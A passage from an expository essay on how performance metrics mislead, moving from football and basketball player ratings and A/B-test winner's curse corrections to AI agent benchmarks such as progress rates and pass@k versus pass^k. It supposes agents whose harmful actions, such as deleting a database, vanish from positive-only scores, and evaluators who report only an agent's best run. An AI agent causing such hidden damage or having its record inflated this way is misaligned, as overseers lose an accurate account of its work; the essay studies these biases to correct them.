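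Van Roy and colleagues trained both methods on the 2017/18 season of the English Premier League and used them to rate actions in 2018/19. The ratings differ most clearly for passes backwards into a team's own penalty area, the marked area in front of its goal, which occur about 19 times a game. Such a pass usually opens up space, but it may give the opponents an excellent chance to score if it goes wrong. All the zones near a team's own goal have an xT close to zero, so xT gives these passes almost no value and leaves out both the benefit and the risk. VAEP rated some of them positive and others negative. For example, a pass that raises the chance of scoring from 1.0% to 1.2% and the chance of conceding from 0.4% to 0.9% has a value of 0.002 − 0.005 = −0.003.

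Leaving out failed actions can also hide good decisions. A defender under pressure with nobody to pass to may kick the ball forward to an opponent, who can attack again at once, or kick it off the pitch, which gives his team time to reorganise. He loses the ball either way, but kicking it off the pitch is better. VAEP can distinguish the two, while xT rates neither.

The two methods ranked players rather differently. Eden Hazard came first in both rankings and 17 players made both top 25s, but Alexis Sánchez was 7th by xT and 106th by VAEP. Van Roy and colleagues attribute much of Sánchez's drop to his having fewer chances to score, and xT also leaves out shots, so risk was probably not the main reason. Nobody knows the true value of these actions, so the comparison can't show which ranking is better.

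Player ratings can become less consistent when a metric includes more. Van Roy and colleagues split the season's data at random into two halves and rated every player in each. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.89 for xT and 0.25 for VAEP. Goals receive high values in VAEP, and a difference of three goals can double or halve a defender's rating. When VAEP was limited to its scoring part and the types of action that xT covers, the correlation rose to 0.59. But a consistent rating isn't necessarily accurate. Players tend to do the same things in the same places, so a measure based on location will be consistent even if it leaves out something important.

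Handball, where goals are much more frequent, seems to suit VAEP better. Broermann, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *H-VAEP and H-xT*, adapted both methods to five seasons of the German league and found the VAEP ratings very stable. Passing contributed −4% of the total value of pivots, the attackers who stand among the defenders close to the goal. Pivots usually have to pass backwards out of a crowded space and often risk losing the ball, which a count of completed passes would not show.

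Football has been slower to develop measures of losing the ball. In *Expected Pass Turnovers (xPT)*, Peters, Parmar and colleagues (2024) found many indicators for attacking play but little research on how teams lose possession. They used 256,433 Premier League passes to estimate how likely each was to fail, given the pressure on the passer and the teammates available. A club can then see which players lose the ball more often than the difficulty of their passes would explain. According to Hudl's *What is Expected Threat (xT)?*, the company's commercial On-Ball Value model includes the chance of conceding, while a rival's model leaves it out.

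### When the best shot lowers the total

A basketball player can harm his team even when his shots go in. In a 2018 playoff game, Russell Westbrook of the Oklahoma City Thunder scored 46 points on 43 shots, and his team lost 96–91. Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn (2019) use this game in *Measuring Spatial Allocative Efficiency in Basketball* to explain that every shot has an opportunity cost, because it takes up a chance that the player or one of his four teammates might have used better.

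An NBA basketball team has 24 seconds to shoot, so a player with a reasonable shot must decide whether to take it or wait. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) illustrates the decision with a game in which a wheel sets the shot's chance of success, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The player may shoot or spin again until the spins run out. With one spin left, he has to shoot and succeeds half the time on average. With two left, he should take the first shot only if its chance is above 50%, which gives him a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% chance of winning. With three left, he should therefore refuse any first shot below 62.5%. Taking a 60% shot at that point lowers his chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, even though the shot looks good by itself. The baseline is what he could expect from waiting, as it was for the optimal value function in the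 previous section.

Waiting for a better shot is not enough if every shot affects the ones that follow. Skinner (2009), in *The price of anarchy in basketball*, compares a team's plays to roads that get slower as more cars use them. The more often a player shoots, the more closely the defenders guard him, and the less often he scores. Skinner plotted season averages for Ray Allen, one of the best shooters of his time, and fitted a straight line:

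*f*(*x*) = 0.75 − 0.62*x*

Here *x* is the share of the team's shots that Allen takes, and *f* is his true shooting percentage, which is half the number of points he scores per shot. Suppose his four teammates always shoot 0.5 by this measure. If the team gives the ball to whoever has the best chance each time, Allen keeps shooting until his percentage falls to 0.5, which happens when he takes 40% of the shots. The team's percentage is then also 0.5, the same as it would be without Allen.

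For any share *x*, the team's figure is

*F* = *x*(0.75 − 0.62*x*) + (1 − *x*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25*x* − 0.62*x*²

The team's scoring rate is highest, at 0.525, when *x* is about 0.20, so someone other than Allen, its best shooter, has to take the shot on about 80% of possessions. Allen then scores at a rate of 0.625, far above his teammates. The team's improvement of 2.5 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation between NBA teams in 2008–09, which was 1.6 points.

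| Allen's share of shots | Allen's average | Value of a further shot by Allen | Team's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.626 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| 30% | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.519 |
| 40% | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.501 |

The third column explains the result because it gives the slope of *x* · *f*(*x*), or 0.75 − 1.24*x*, which accounts for how a further shot makes Allen's other shots less effective. At a share of 30%, another shot adds only 0.378, less than a teammate's 0.5. An evaluator who judged each shot separately would still tell Allen to shoot more, because his average is 0.564. Skinner and Goldman state the general rule that in the best strategy, all options have the same marginal value but usually different averages.

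In another of Skinner's examples, the team improves when it loses an important player. A guard runs towards the basket and either shoots or passes to the centre, who can shoot or pass to the other guard. If the players choose the best option at each step, the first guard makes every run and succeeds half the time. The centre and the second guard share the shots and each make two thirds, so the play scores 33% of the time. Without the centre, the guards share the work equally and score 37.5% of the time. The best arrangement uses all three players and scores 43%, but the second guard has to make half of the runs even though the first is better at it. The centre handles the ball on every play and makes two thirds of his shots, so his figures don't show that the team would do better without him.

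Skinner says he has no hard statistical evidence that real teams lose points this way. Allen's line is based on one career, without its first three seasons, and on the assumption that defenders always respond the same way. Allen may also have shot more in seasons when his teammates were weak, and weak teammates would have made him easier to guard.

Sandholtz and colleagues provide some indirect support for Skinner's curves. Using 224,567 shots from the 2016–17 season, they calculated how many more points each line-up would have scored if, at every spot on the court, its best shooter had taken the most shots, its second-best shooter the second most, and so on. In one made-up example, reassigning shots from three-point range raises the expected total from 20.34 to 21.18. Of the 30 teams' starting line-ups, 17 allocated shots significantly better than chance. But each point a line-up lost by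 this measure was associated with only about 0.6 fewer points in actual scoring. One explanation they suggest is that the calculation keeps each player's accuracy fixed, when players probably become less accurate as they shoot more. The measure also leaves out defensive pressure and the time left to shoot, so the gap between 1 and 0.6 doesn't prove that Skinner's curves are right.

Duma and Benaharon (2026), in *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes*, concluded that teams' mixtures of shots are already close to the best available, though teams should shoot somewhat more from next to the basket. Their model also keeps accuracy fixed, so it does not test Skinner's argument, but it does include what happens after a miss. Outside fast breaks, the attacking team recovers the ball after 38% of misses from next to the basket and about 26% of missed three-point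 shots. A miss is therefore not worth zero either, and its value depends on the type of shot.

### Judging players by the team's result

All these methods can value an action only if someone has recorded it, and a defender's failure to follow his opponent may never be recorded. *Plus-minus* avoids this problem by ignoring individual actions. It is the points a player's team scores while he is on court minus the points it concedes. If a player scores 20 points but his team is outscored 58 to 50 while he is on court, his plus-minus is −8. That figure includes the effect of any defensive mistakes he made, even if nobody noticed them.

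*Win probability added*, or WPA, scores each play, good or bad, by how much it changes a team's chance of winning. *DIAMOND* (Kang, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in baseball, where tables of past games give that chance from the inning, the score, the runners and so on. A hit that helps one team counts equally against the other. A team's plays add up to its final chance of winning minus its starting chance, so if both teams start at 50%, the winner's total must be +0.5 and the loser's −0.5. A total that counts only favourable plays has no such limit. In a game where the lead changes repeatedly, the loser's favourable plays could add up to +2 and the winner's to +2.5, so the loser's total would look impressive too.

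The sum is right for the team but may be wrong for individual players. If the scorer credits every change to the batter and the pitcher, a fielder who stands in the wrong place lowers the pitcher's WPA. The tables also describe average teams, but the value of a play such as a stolen base depends on who bats next.

Plus-minus depends on teammates even more heavily, since everyone on the court gets the same credit for each point. Analysts can compare a player's results across different line-ups, but two players who always appear together will have identical figures. The Hardball Times' *How Do We Assign Credit for Catching Base-Stealers?* shows how much adjusting for teammates can change a player's figures in baseball, where the pitcher and catcher share the work of stopping runners. With Chris Carpenter pitching, 65% of attempted steals failed. Adjusting for his catchers, mostly the outstanding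 Yadier Molina, lowered the figure to 48%.

Valuing each player independently doesn't solve the problem. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, tried to value the movements of all 22 players in 95 Japanese league matches. A model that valued each player separately rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of situations away from the ball. If a whole team did this, nobody would stay back to defend. Their own model, which accounts for how players' decisions depend on one another, rated no single choice as best in more than 17.63% of situations. That is more believable, but there are no true values to check it against.

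The other drawback of judging a player by his team's result is noise. Suppose both teams score two points on 55% of their possessions and nothing on the rest, and a player is on court for 50 possessions by each side. If possessions are independent, which Skinner and Goldman report is a fairly accurate assumption, his plus-minus has a standard deviation of about 10 points from chance alone. If he really improves his team's result by 2 points a game, it would take about 100 games, more than the 82 in an NBA regular season, for his average to be two standard errors above zero.

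## How much of a total of favourable results is chance?

Chance makes a basketball player's plus-minus imprecise, but over many games his good and bad luck tend to cancel. They don't cancel in a positive-only metric, because a lucky result adds to the total and an unlucky one counts as zero. Random variation therefore raises the total, whether it comes from the actions or from errors in measuring them.

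### Missing cases and zeros

Truncation, which leaves out the unfavourable cases, and censoring, which records them as zero, give the same total but different averages. In the first section's example, agent A took four actions worth +30, +20, −30 and +20. The truncated record is +30, +20, +20 and the censored one is +30, +20, 0, +20. Both add up to 70, but the truncated average is 70/3 = 23.3 and the censored average is 70/4 = 17.5, while the true average is 10.

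The censored average always equals the truncated average multiplied by the share of favourable actions, here 23.3 × 0.75. The truncated average is more misleading because it ignores that share. An agent with one action worth +30 and 99 harmful ones has a truncated average of 30 and a censored average of 0.3. Neither average measures the damage the 99 actions did, but the censored record includes them as zeros, so readers can see that most of the agent's actions were not favourable.

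### How variation raises the score

Suppose the values of an agent's actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and φ(*z*) the height of its curve at *z*. An action is then favourable with probability Φ(μ/σ), and the favourable actions have an average value of μ + σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ). Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, use this standard result to study tests of website features. Multiplying it by the probability of a favourable action gives the expected positive-only score per action:

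E[max(*X*, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

The table applies the formula to an erratic agent that does harm on average and a steady agent that does good.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of an action | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.3 |
| Share of favourable actions | 40% | 84% |
| Average with truncation | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| Average with censoring at zero | 0.573 | 0.325 |
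| Expected net effect of 100 actions | −50 | +30 |

The erratic agent's score is −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 = 0.573, which is 76% higher than the steady agent's, although its actions leave the project worse off. It would still match the steady agent's score if its average action did 1.25 units of harm. A larger standard deviation always increases the score, whatever the mean, so gross gain favours riskier actions.

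If the values were normally distributed, an evaluator could estimate the net effect from a censored record. A 40.1% share of favourable actions means that μ/σ is −0.25. The formula then gives a score of 0.286σ, so a score of 0.573 implies that σ is 2 and μ is −0.5. But this assumes that the unseen losses follow the same normal curve as the recorded gains. If the agent occasionally deletes a whole database, that action still appears in the record as a zero, and the estimate will be far too favourable.

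### Gains that never happened

The erratic agent's good actions really did produce 0.573 units of good per action, and the only mistake was leaving out the harm. Measurement error can add gains that never happened. Suppose an action has no effect, but its estimated value varies around zero with a standard error of *s*. Setting μ to 0 and σ to *s* in the formula gives 0.399*s*, so each useless action adds about 0.4 standard errors to the total on average. If an evaluator measures the time saved by 1,000 useless actions, each with a standard error of one minute, the total will be about 400 minutes.

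Collecting more data on each action reduces these false gains. Four times as much data halves the standard error, and so halves the credit for doing nothing. More data would not reduce the erratic agent's score, because its actions really do vary that much. Measuring more actions doesn't help in either case. Chou and colleagues make the same point about website tests, where the bias shrinks with more users in each test, but not with more tests.

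Usually the estimates vary both because the true values differ and because of measurement error. If the true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is also 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The positive-only score is then 0.399 × √2 = 0.56 per action measured. The true effect of the actions with favourable estimates is only half that, 0.28 per action measured, because half of the variance in the estimates is error.

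### The winner's curse in online experiments

Technology companies have this problem when they add up the results of their experiments. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't have it. It launches the features that did well, and managers often judge a team by the sum of the estimated gains. Because of the *winner's curse*, the launched features tend to be those whose estimates were too high, so the sum is too high as well.

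Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives a formula for the size of the bias. If a feature's true effect is μ, its estimate has a standard error of *s* and the company launches it only if the estimate exceeds *k*, a launched feature's estimate is too high on average by

*s*φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*k* − μ)/*s*

A common threshold is 1.96 standard errors. The table measures everything in standard errors.

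| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.05 | 0.05 |

The winner's curse is worst for small effects and small experiments. Launching every feature with a positive estimate adds an average of 0.4 standard errors of false gain per useless feature tested. Requiring an estimate above 1.96 standard errors cuts this to 0.06, but the useless features that still pass appear to gain an average of 2.34 standard errors instead of 0.8.

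The true effects in real experiments are unknown, but analysts can compare two independent estimates of the same effect. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, using 1,026 experiments by one product team. They randomly split the users in each experiment into halves A and B, then selected the 168 experiments with a *p*-value below 0.1 in half A. If no feature had any effect, about 103 would have passed by chance. In half B, which played no part in the selection, the estimated effects in these experiments were generally closer to zero. The gap was wider in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, and very large effects needed little correction.

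### Correcting the total

*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) proposed a correction for the total at the home-rental company Airbnb. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts the error that selection is expected to add to the total. If a company launches every feature with a measured effect above *k*, each test adds an expected error of *s*φ((*k* − μ)/*s*). The sum covers every test, including those of rejected features, because any of them could have passed by luck. A company that kept records only of its successes could not calculate the correction.

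Since μ is unknown, Lee and Shen substitute each test's own estimate. That estimate is noisy, so the correction can be too small or too large. For useless features and a threshold of zero, it removes an average of 0.28 standard errors per test when the error is 0.40. With a threshold of 1.96, it removes 0.11 when the error is 0.06. Deng and colleagues also point out that the correction applies to the total and doesn't show how much to subtract from each feature. When a reader of his statistics blog doubted that Airbnb's method was very effective, Andrew Gelman replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* that the right approach is a multilevel model, which estimates how much true effects vary between experiments and adjusts each result accordingly.

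Another solution is *data splitting*, in which the company picks the winner using data from some of the users and measures its effect in the rest. Luck in the first part can't inflate the second estimate, but each step has less data. Chou and colleagues, at Netflix, used *cross-validation* to make better use of the data. They divided each experiment's users into several groups, picked a winner using all but one group, measured that winner in the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. The resulting estimate is slightly too low because a choice based on fewer users is a little worse, but using more groups reduces this bias.

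Netflix used the method to compare rules for deciding what to launch. Its main measure of success changes slowly, so it decides by a *proxy*, a faster measure that should predict the main one. If the users who get a new feature are by chance unusually keen, both measures will look better even if the feature does nothing. Choosing by one measure and adding up gains in another therefore doesn't prevent the winner's curse. In a simulation by Chou and colleagues, the uncorrected method ranked a bad proxy above a good one when experiments were small, while cross-validation ranked the good one higher at every size.

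They then applied it to 123 past Netflix experiments. In the uncorrected totals, a rule that accepted significant results on either the old or the new proxy did far better than a rule that accepted them only on the new one. With cross-validation, the two rules looked about equally good. The more permissive rule still beat the existing one by an estimated 33%, with *p*-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it.

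Which correction is best depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose two designs have true values of 10 and 9, but a test estimates them at 9.5 and 11. The company picks the second design and expects 11, which is 2 more than it will get. Compared with the best available value of 10, the estimate is only 1 too high. The company loses 1 by picking the wrong design. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that the first error minus the second always equals the loss from a wrong choice.

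Adding up the gains from launched features requires estimates that match what the company will actually get. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, a form of cross-validation had the least bias against that standard when the two designs were equal or fairly similar, while the uncorrected estimate had the least when one design was much better. The uncorrected estimate was also the best guide for choosing a design, because it uses all the data. A correction can make an estimate so uncertain that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats what it already has.

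Splitting also offers less protection when a model's predictions replace measured outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the estimated improvement can be entirely spurious and arbitrarily large, even with random assignment, an accurate and well-calibrated model, and separate data for evaluation. Netflix's method avoids this problem because it measures the chosen version directly in users whose data weren't used to choose it.

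### Shrinking the estimates

*Shrinkage* keeps all the data together and moves each estimate towards the average effect. If true effects vary around a mean of *m* with variance σ², and an estimate *x* has a standard error of *s*, the shrunk estimate is

*wx* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + *s*²)

If *m* is 0 and both σ and *s* are 1, *w* is a half and an estimate of 2 becomes 1. If the assumptions about the true effects are right, features with an estimate of 2 have an average true effect of 1. That average already includes the features whose estimates were high by luck, so selecting features by their estimates introduces no further bias.

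Kessler applied this correction to the features that met Amazon's standard launch criteria in 2023, and the shrunk total was 41% of the uncorrected one. Product group 3 had a higher uncorrected total than group 2, but its shrunk total was only about half of group 2's. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected total ran from 97% to 103% of that total. It did not reveal the overestimate because such an interval allows for random error in each estimate but not for selecting estimates that were high by chance.

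The 41% is an estimate, since nobody knows the true total. Kessler assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution, then used simulations to test what happens when they don't. Shrinkage usually still had less bias than simple addition, but it did worse when the true standard deviation was more than twice the assumed one. Very large effects are a particular difficulty because the formula reduces every estimate by the same proportion if the standard errors are equal, so in the example above it would halve the estimate for a real breakthrough.

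Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tried to solve this at Meta by letting the amount of shrinkage depend on the size of the estimate. They replace σ² in the formula with (*x*² + σ²)/4. If σ and *s* are again 1, an estimate of 2 becomes 1.11 instead of 1, and an estimate of 10 becomes 9.62 instead of 5.

The method was checked on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users. The table gives the average gap between each estimate and the repeated result, multiplied by 1,000.

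| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Size-dependent shrinkage | 1.012 |

The new method reduced the error by 21%. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the repeated experiments, which no correction of the originals could remove. An earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), reported that the 90% intervals contained the repeated result 92% of the time without correction and 91% of the time with either form of shrinkage, so the uncorrected intervals were not obviously wrong here. Selection may have distorted these experiments less than it distorted Amazon's total.

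### Checking the total with a holdout

None of these corrections accounts for interactions like the one between the two website changes, and Kessler lists this as a limitation. Gains may also fade once a feature stops being new. A *holdout* measures the combined effect directly. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets all the launched features, and compares the two groups at the end.

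Eppo, which sells software for running experiments, says the holdout usually shows a smaller gain than the sum of the tests because of fading novelty, interactions and the winner's curse. It says the winner's curse may be the strongest of these causes, and that interactions are rare but tend to cancel gains. Split's *Experiment results put together are a lot more than my actual growth* suggests using the ratio of the holdout's gain to the tests' total to estimate how much to shrink results. If the tests add up to a 10% gain and the holdout shows 4%, the company could multiply the total of its next set of tests by 0.4. But this ratio combines all three causes, and the next set of features may lose their novelty or interact differently.

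A holdout has random error too. If 5% of users are in the holdout, the comparison has a standard error 2.3 times that of a test that divides the same users equally. That may still be better than adding up the results of separate tests. The sum of 25 equally divided tests has a standard error five times that of a single one, if their errors are independent, and the winner's curse adds bias as well. The main drawback of a holdout is that its users go without the improvements for months.

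### When the harm has already happened

The same corrections are of limited use for an AI agent. When a company rejects a feature, only the users who had it during the test ever receive it. The company is right to leave the feature out of its total, which is supposed to describe only what it launched, so the only bias comes from noise in the estimates for the features that passed. But an agent's harmful action has usually already affected the project, so leaving it out makes the total wrong even if every measurement is exact.

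The earlier example, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation and standard error of 1, shows the difference. The figures are averages per feature tested or action taken.

| Case | Sum of favourable estimates | After ideal shrinkage | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, with the unfavourable ones rejected | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Actions that have all taken effect | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0 |

Shrinkage gives the right answer for the features. For the agent, it removes the gains that never happened but leaves 0.28 of real gains, which the uncounted harm cancels. Data splitting would also give such an agent 0 or more on average if the evaluator still counted only the actions that looked favourable in the first set of data.

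The agent's evaluator can more simply add up all the estimates, positive and negative. This avoids the winner's curse because nobody selects the favourable estimates, and errors in both directions tend to cancel. For 100 actions in this example, measurement error gives the signed total a standard error of 10, while the positive-only total is too high by 56 on average. A holdout also counts the harm, and a later section explains how to run one for a deployed agent.

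Some agents' actions can be screened like a company's candidate features. If a programmer tests each of a coding agent's changes before accepting it, the evaluator can leave out the rejected changes, since they are never used, but should expect the accepted ones to perform somewhat worse than they did in the tests.

Even for real gains, shrinkage works only when results are selected from tests of many different changes. Mudd and colleagues distinguish this from selecting among repeated tests of the same change. Suppose a company tests one useless feature 40 times, and one test passes the 1.96 threshold with an estimate of 2.34 standard errors. Halving that estimate still leaves a gain of 1.17 standard errors, whereas the average of all 40 tests would be close to zero. An evaluator who runs an agent several times and reports only its best attempt is also selecting among repeated tests of the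 same thing.

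## When is it fair to score an agent by its best moment?

Evaluators who score an agent by its best moment either record the furthest point it reaches within one run or run it several times and keep the best result. When scores are noisy, reporting only the best one exaggerates what the agent can do. A best score can mislead even when every measurement is exact, because the user may be unable to get the best result without also getting the others, or may not know which result was best.

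### The furthest point in one run

Most benchmarks for AI agents report a success rate, the share of tasks completed. It gives an agent that finished three quarters of a task the same zero as an agent that did nothing. To tell them apart, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, a benchmark of 1,013 environments including simulated households, games and websites, introduced a *progress rate*. For a task with *K* subgoals, the rate after step *t* is

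*r*(*t*) = the maximum, over all states up to *t*, of (subgoals matched in that state)/*K*

In one task the agent has to put a clean egg in a microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25.

The rate is a maximum, so it can never fall. That makes sense for a subgoal like opening the fridge, since an agent that closes the door after taking out the egg has lost nothing. But if the agent cleans the egg and then throws it in the bin, its rate stays at 0.75 even though the agent has to start again with another egg.

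If progress starts at zero, this *running maximum* lies between the net effect and the gross gain. In the first section's example, agent A's progress went from 0 to 30, 50, 20 and 40, so its net effect was 40, its running maximum 50 and its gross gain 70. The running maximum, like the earlier rule that gives credit only for getting further than before, stops agents from raising their score by going in circles but ignores permanent losses. If A had fallen from 50 to 0 and stayed there, it would still have scored 50.

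Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, used this progress rate to study whether agents should stop when they are stuck. They point out that a robot repeating its mistakes could damage objects around it. But since the rate never falls, stopping a run early can only lower its score or leave it unchanged. They count all steps after the last new subgoal as redundant, whether the agent wandered or undid its own work. Their measures therefore capture the progress lost and the steps saved by stopping early, but not the damage prevented.

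They also measure the harm from stopping early by counting only the tasks where progress fell, the reverse of a positive-only metric. With one 70-billion-parameter model on household tasks, this loss averaged 5.8 percentage points. Average progress still rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, so the gains on other tasks must have averaged 8.7 points.

### Progress that can fall

*AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano et al., 2024) also divides tasks into milestones, but its progress rate can go down in some tasks, such as Mastermind, where the agent guesses a secret code and is told how many digits are correct. If the code is 5618, the guess 2318 has two digits in the right place and scores 0.5. If the agent then tries 2143, its progress falls to 0. As with removing the old database, a negative change here isn't always a mistake. It does no damage, because the agent can go back to its earlier guess and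 may have learned something from the bad one.

In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train agents to estimate their own progress. They use another measure, the *decline rate*, which is the share of runs in which the estimate drops by more than 10 percentage points in one step. For a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site, the decline rate was 30.58% in failed runs and 0.03% in successful ones.

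This may not show that failing agents lose ground, because the agent made these estimates after learning whether the run had succeeded, and it had been instructed that the values should generally not decrease. A drop may also only correct an earlier error. In one run, the agent put its progress at 100%, then went back to 0% when it realised that the product it had chosen was unsuitable. It had never been close to finishing, so it had lost no real progress.

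Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, used human reviewers instead. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a discussion forum and a map. The reviewers divided each task into conditions they could check, and used screenshots and other records to mark which conditions held after each action. A change in progress is negative if the agent leaves a correct state, overwrites a valid input or backtracks unnecessarily. The researchers also record the highest progress the agent has reached so far, which they call attained progress, so a later mistake doesn't erase the evidence that the agent had already completed the task. Attained progress shows how far the agent got, and subtracting its current progress from that figure shows how much it lost.

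The audit found errors by both the agent and the benchmark's automatic evaluator. In four sets of runs with GPT-5.5, the evaluator had rejected 47 successful runs, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. Correcting these mistakes raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best set, the agent completed 63 tasks and failed 102. The most common cause of failure, in 32 cases, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 13 cases the agent ran out of actions before reaching what it needed, and in another 13 it answered too early.

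Reviewers could trace progress in 40 of the failures in which the agent used all 25 of its permitted actions. Progress in these runs peaked at 56.2% on average, and eight reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%. A running maximum would therefore give these failed runs an average score above 50%.

However, the reviewers had a category for runs that reached the required state and then spoiled it or failed to stop properly, and they gave this as the main cause of at most one of the 102 failures. Gan and colleagues don't add up the smaller losses, and the agent attempted each task only once in each set. The audit therefore shows how to record lost progress, but not how much of it a running maximum usually conceals.

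### The best of several attempts

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so evaluators often run an agent several times on each task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Its counterpart, *pass^k*, is the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the second measure for agents that handle customers' requests at a simulated shop and airline. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

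pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Suppose an agent makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.999, while the chance that all eight succeed is 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017. The same success rate can therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on which measure is used.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, the estimates are

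pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

With six successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three. Four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so the estimated probability is 0.967 for at least one success in three attempts and 0.167 for three successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting the observed success rate directly into the formula for pass@*k* gives estimates that are too low on average.

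Applying the formulas to an average over many tasks causes a different error. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks in *τ-bench*. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on 0.61⁸, or 2%, of them. The actual figure was about 25%, because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Unequal difficulty also makes the formula overstate pass@*k*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally difficult, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The success rates measured for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

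The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and a Claude Opus model on 17, but Opus succeeded all eight times on six tasks and Gemini on none. A bank that wanted an agent to handle transactions unsupervised would have picked the wrong model if it had used pass@8, which counts a task as solved when any of the eight attempts succeeds.

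*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, each attempted 20 times. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of its attempts. It completed 89.35% of tasks at least once and 10.93% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, succeeding in 66.50% of attempts and completing 47.53% of tasks every time.

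Partial progress can also be scored by the best attempt. *MaxProgressRate@k*, from *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), is the share of subgoals achieved in the best of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. On easy airline tasks with simulated expert users, Mistral Large achieved 65% of the subgoals on average and GPT-4.1 95%, yet over 20 attempts both had a perfect MaxProgressRate. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure hardly distinguishes between models on easy tasks, and they add others that reward faster progress.

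Their scoring can also miss damage within the best attempt. When they plot progress over a conversation, they assume that an agent cannot undo a completed milestone. ToolSandbox, one of the benchmarks they adapted, also defines "minefields" (events that must not happen), but they used only its milestones. An agent that reaches every milestone but triggers a minefield on the way would still get full marks.

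### When failed attempts can be thrown away

Scoring an agent by its best attempt is reasonable if the aim is to learn what it can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that pass@*k*, with many attempts, shows whether the agent can ever solve a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the gap between one attempt and several to identify solutions that an agent can find, but not consistently. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, though pass@*k* doesn't predict by how much. An agent that fails every attempt may still have some chance of solving the task.

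A high pass@*k* is useful in practice only if someone can easily recognise the successful attempt and any damage from the failed ones is easy to undo. Searching for a mathematical proof can meet both conditions, because a program called a proof checker can test every step of a proof written in a formal language. If an agent writes eight proofs and the checker accepts one, the mathematician can use that proof and delete the rest. The seven failures used some computing time but don't make the accepted proof less correct. The mathematician only has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

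Yao and colleagues draw a similar line. They consider pass@*k* suitable for tasks like programming, where good tests are available, and pass^*k* suitable for tasks like customer service, where people need the agent to be reliable. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that software tests are less thorough than proof checkers and may accept faulty programs or reject good ones. (The next section looks at how well coding agents judge finished work.)

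To see how much the checking matters, suppose again that 60% of an agent's attempts are right, and that a reviewer accepts half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the reviewer accepts 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones. So 60% of the accepted work is right, the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

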